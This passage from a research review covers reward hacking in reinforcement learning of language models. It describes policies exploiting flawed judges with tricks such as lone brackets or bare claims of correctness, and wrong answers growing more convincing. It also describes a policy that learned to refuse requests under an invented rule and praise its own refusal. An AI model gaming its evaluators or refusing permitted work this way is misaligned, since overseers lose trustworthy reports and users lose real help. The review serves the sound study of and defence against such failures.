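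We can build such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of scoring above it to $1/t$. Suppose the reference policy scores above $u$ with probability $1/u^2$ for $u \ge 1$, so its average score is 2.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | Chance after | New average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 3.96 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

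The average score doubles in both cases, but the higher threshold uses far less KL divergence. An exponential tail doesn't allow this saving. If the chance of a score above $u$ is $e^{-u}$, the same change at a threshold of 100 raises the average by about 1 and takes a KL divergence of 0.94, and a higher threshold doesn't reduce the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's average true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero if error and true quality are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit. Their proof also requires the proxy reward to have a continuous distribution. Independence is a strong condition, and the result can fail without it. Suppose true quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward model makes errors with a variance of 4 on answers within one point of average and none on the rest.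 As we raise the minimum proxy score for keeping an answer, the average true quality of the kept answers falls back to 0, because the highest scores come from large positive errors on ordinary answers.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The reward models Kwa's team tested also didn't show clear signs of heavy tails. Starling-7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were close to a normal distribution. The team also searched for strange texts that would get very high scores. The best one was so improbable that writing it 1 per cent of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The team concludes that the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues measured probably came from errors that depend on quality, not from heavy tails.

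Many self-rewards avoid this problem. A judge that scores out of 5 has a fixed maximum. The implicit reward doesn't, but it can't be heavy-tailed on its reference policy's answers. The average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those answers is at most 1, because the reference probabilities cancel and leave the trained policy's probabilities, which sum to at most 1. The chance of a reward above $u$ is therefore at most $e^{-u/\beta}$. Both kinds of reward can still be wrong in ways that a policy learns to exploit.

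### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A policy can exploit a flaw in its judge only if it sometimes writes answers that trigger it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this to predict which flaw training would exploit first. They studied judges that check answers to mathematics problems against a reference answer. Some of these judges accept a lone bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

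For each of 14 such tricks, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates the trick's exposure. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2 per cent of answers and is accepted 60 per cent of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 0.5 per cent of answers and is accepted 90 per cent of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times, so the first trick should take over sooner even though the judge is better at catching it.

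Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, contained one of these tricks. The team therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by tricks at three doses. They recorded their predictions and then trained the policy with GRPO in 36 main runs, covering seven judges. In ten further runs, they either blocked one trick with a rule or included only two tricks in the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often each method identified the first trick to take over.

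| Runs | Runs with exploitation | Exposure correct | Judge's error rate alone correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| One trick blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Only two tricks included | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The judge's overall accuracy did not predict which tricks would succeed. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9 per cent accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3 per cent in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the other.

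Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When the policy rarely solves a problem, a successful trick may earn the only reward in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. On average, a successful trick's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

The method predicts which trick takes over first, but another can replace it later. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, a different trick that fools the judge more often has the advantage, as long as the policy still writes it sometimes. In four runs with two tricks, the trick with the higher judge error rate did not take over first, but in three of them it had replaced the other by step 300. A self-rewarding model would be harder to predict, because each update could change both how often it writes a trick and how often it accepts one.

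These results come from one small policy deliberately seeded with known tricks. In the three runs without seeding, the policy didn't exploit any tricks in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues warn that larger policies may find tricks outside their list, and exposure can't rank tricks that nobody has measured.

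## Do other judges catch what the model's own judge misses?

A common safeguard against a flawed judge is to add a second one, ideally a larger model from another company. This helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. In several experiments from 2026, judges shared many of their mistakes, although a much stronger judge can help a lot when it supplies the reward.

### A test with a hidden answer key

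Chenyu Zhou tested this safeguard in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, after training Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K with only a final answer and a short explanation. Zhou switched off its reasoning mode to keep its accuracy low, so that there would be plenty of mistakes to catch. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected.

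Zhou also kept an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw and that had no effect on training. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, more than four times the true accuracy, which stayed near 0.20.

The wrong answers had become more convincing. The share accepted by a frozen copy of the starting model still rose from 65 to 89 per cent on a sample of 128 problems, so the judge hadn't simply become more lenient. The wrong answers the frozen copy accepted were neatly laid out and shorter than before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

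To check whether DPO caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded exact matches to the correct answers. The difference between the pass rate and the accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts. But accuracy rose by only 3 points, so even a correct reward couldn't improve the model much in such a short run. The model therefore lost little accuracy by training on its own verdicts, but the score became useless as a measure of progress.

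Whether the pass rate diverges from the accuracy also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the two diverged in three of five runs.

### How far can the judge drift from the truth?

Zhou measures the inflation by the judge-truth gap, which is the judge's pass rate minus the true accuracy. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$, and subtracting $a$ gives

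$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

Before training, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.209. As judge, it accepted 65.1 per cent of its wrong answers and rejected 3.6 per cent of its correct ones. The wrong acceptances added 0.515 to the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy, and the wrong rejections subtracted 0.008, leaving a gap of 0.507. After training, the gap averaged 0.735.

The gap is largest, at $1-a$, when the judge accepts everything. It can reach 0.80 for a model that is right 20 per cent of the time, but only 0.10 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. This limit follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments are useful because they show how close training comes to it.

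| Task | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GSM-Plus (a variant of GSM8K), with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The judge was still poor at spotting errors when the model could reason. After training, it accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers on GSM-Plus, but the model gave few wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the gap is negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

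A strict judge lowers the risk for a model that is often wrong, but doesn't remove it. At the start, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong GSM8K answers. The gap between its scores and its accuracy still grew, though by less than Qwen3-4B's. Qwen3-8B was stricter than Qwen3-4B at first, accepting 44 per cent of its own wrong answers, but after training, a frozen copy of it accepted 93 per cent. Developers can roughly gauge the risk before training by multiplying the share of answers that are wrong by the share of those that the judge accepts. For Qwen3-4B this is 0.79 × 0.65, or about 0.51.

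### Judges from other families

Zhou then gave Qwen3-4B's answers to judges not used in its training. The table covers the mildest of three runs. The panel accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all do.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training | Correct answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
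| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the policy had trained only on its own verdicts. The panel still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than Llama alone, and the average over the three runs was 65 per cent. The panel also rejected more than a third of the correct answers, so its approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

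Training on the panel's verdicts raised the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted from 41 to 73 per cent, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

### Why do judges share mistakes?

Without an answer key, a judge can score only how plausible an answer looks, and different models tend to rate the same answers as plausible. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished. Each of three judges accepts 20 per cent of the clumsy ones and 90 per cent of the polished ones, which is 55 per cent overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 17 per cent of the time. In this example they do so 37 per cent of the time, because nearly all of their shared mistakes are on polished answers.

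If training makes all the wrong answers polished, that figure rises to 73 per cent, and the share of wrong answers that a majority vote accepts rises from 54 to 97 per cent. Zhou proves that this problem affects every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. The proof assumes that the judges share only their response to plausibility.

Real judges also make mistakes that the others don't share, and a panel reduces those. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging the judges' scores doesn't reduce the errors they share. Developers also can't find shared errors by looking for answers on which the judges disagree, since the judges all make the same mistake.

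Tests that involve no training suggest that shared errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the most accurate judges for a panel also makes the panel less independent.

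Large panels can therefore add little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families classified how pairs of sentences were logically related, and together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. On one dataset the panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8, and on another the panel was more than 6 points behind its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model gave the right answer, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

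A panel of judges can also reject the same good answers that a single judge rejects. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Small judges, set to be strict, doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The training data contained only twelve such correct answers, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of them. The trained models then said "I don't know" for 85 to 95 per cent of the former capitals they had known. When Yue and Vance blocked those words, Llama-3.1-8B, trained with one of these judges, could still name nearly all of the capitals it had refused to give.

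With the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, the models refused none of these questions. This is partly because Yue and Vance had made the small judges stricter by raising their thresholds, but had not raised Sonnet's. But even when four small judges each accepted as many answers as an answer key would, two of them made Llama refuse about 40 per cent of the questions about capitals.

### Making the judge answer first

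The defence that worked best in Zhou's experiments was commit-first judging, in which the judge writes down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and the candidate passes only if the two match. With this method, the judge accepted 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, even though the candidate was in view throughout. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if uncertain, it accepted 71.9 per cent.

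A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93 per cent of them, so its limit is about 7 per cent. When told only to recompute, it accepted ten times that share of wrong answers, so the answers it had seen must have influenced its verdicts.

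Zhou also used this kind of check as the training reward, hiding the candidate answer from the judge while it solved each problem. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

The experiment's setup favours this defence because the judge was much better at the task than the policy. Qwen3-4B answered about 20 per cent of the problems correctly as the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, but could solve 93 per cent as the judge. In ordinary self-reward, the two would be about equally good at the task and would often make the same mistakes. A reward for matching the judge's answer would then reward the policy for repeating its usual answer, much as majority voting does.

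Commit-first judging helped on programming problems only when the judge could solve them. Zhou had several Qwen3 models choose the best of 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. Committing first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same pattern with a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. An automated search repeatedly generated programs and kept those with the best combined score from the judge and some visible tests. On one task, merging overlapping intervals, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. The judge had described the faulty line accurately and praised it. Commit-first judging reduced both counts to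 zero.

On another task, reading durations written as text, the judge's own solution was wrong, and commit-first judging raised the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. Gozel recommends having the judge attempt the tasks first and checking its solutions with tests it has never seen, which cost pennies in this case. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one. Haiku was also much harder to mislead, even without committing first. This kind of failure was possible on only two of Gozel's four tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a smaller judge would do better.

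A judge that grades against its own answers also can't detect when a policy has become more accurate than the judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the scores were too high for less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones. A policy trained this way would lose reward for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

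### What if there is no single right answer?

Commit-first judging can't be used for open-ended writing, because a good short story needn't match the one the judge wrote, whereas a correct sum will match the judge's if the judge is also correct. Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this for future work.

Giving the judge more information can also help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, and found that the material they were given mattered more than the choice of judge. On questions with one right answer, a reference answer helped. On news summaries, showing the judge the original article helped, but adding a correct reference summary removed most of that benefit.

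Another option is to use exact checks wherever possible. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a model to predict what a computer terminal, website or app would return. The reward came from a judge with a rubric and from programs that checked some of the predictions, in a ratio of 9 to 1. The model had learned to put self-praise in its predictions, such as a remark that an operation had succeeded. The team credits the exact checks with limiting this, along with stricter judging instructions and passing only the prediction itself to the judge.

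### When does a stronger judge help?

The best evidence for stronger judges comes from training with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but had no effect on training.

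Every 25 steps, the team looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

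With the weaker judge, results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of the gain. With the stronger judge, they were still improving at the end of training. The panel may share some of GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes, which would make that model's exploitation rate look too low, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising to the end, so they gave no indication of when to stop.

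Even the stronger judge didn't correct for a flawed rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content.

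A stronger second judge can also give high ratings to worthless output. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from small judges that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's ratings. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the scores they gave rose while GPT-OSS-120B's ratings fell. When they reasoned first, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings rose too, so the policy appeared to have improved.

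But the policy had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add a note that the refusal was appropriate. This also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's on about 90 per cent of creative-writing prompts. Anyone who read a few of the responses would have seen the problem.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy?

A judge might be hard to exploit because it is good at judging, or because it is much more capable than the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against frozen judges of different sizes. The smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, started at 33 per cent accuracy.

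| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers and the policy kept more of its accuracy. But judges of similar size from different families ranged from 47 to 89 per cent. Even the best judge only prevented a decline in accuracy. With exact answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5 points and the smaller one gained 2, which could be chance. The smaller policy may therefore have had little to gain from this training, whatever the reward.

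The judge's ability seemed to matter more than its lead over the policy. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7B judge had over the larger one, yet the smaller policy exploited its judge 3.5 times sooner. Wang tested only 12 combinations, which is too few to settle the question, and only one had a judge smaller than the policy.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller, weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept climbing. Weakening the judge further made accuracy fall sooner.

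The team then added a critic instead of another judge. The same policy also learned to argue that its solutions were wrong, and the judge read these objections before deciding. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on exact answers. Accuracy also held up much better as training went on. The critic needed a word limit because it otherwise won by writing at length.

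### How far do the results conflict?

Wang's and Zhou's results on shared mistakes are closer than they first appear. Wang had Llama-3.2-3B re-score wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted, and measured the rise in its acceptance rate as a fraction of the largest possible rise. For answers accepted by the weakest Qwen judge, the figure was close to zero or negative. For the two stronger judges, it was between 0.07 and 0.36. In Zhou's experiment, the Llama judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48.0 per cent to 56.8 per cent, which is 0.17 on the same scale. Gemma's figure was 0.65, so the choice of second judge matters a lot.

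The second judge, Llama-3.2-3B, already accepted about half of the policies' wrong answers before training, so it would have missed many of them anyway. A low figure therefore doesn't mean that it caught the mistakes.

The main disagreement is over how much a stronger judge helps, which may be partly because the judges had different roles. In Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-14B graded answers that had already been optimised to score well with a smaller model from the same family. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the stronger judge supplied the reward, so the policy never trained on the weaker judge's mistakes. The gap in ability between the stronger and weaker judges was probably also larger in that study, where GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92 per cent of criteria, compared with 76 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

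The tasks differed too. Zhou's judges gave one verdict on the whole answer, and a judge can overlook a wrong sum in a neatly laid out answer. With a rubric, the judge answers narrower questions, such as whether an answer mentions a particular side effect, so its general impression matters less. Zhou also kept accuracy near 20 per cent, which left many wrong answers for a judge to miss. With reasoning switched on, the same model answered more than three-quarters of GSM8K questions correctly, and the gap after training was only about 0.1.
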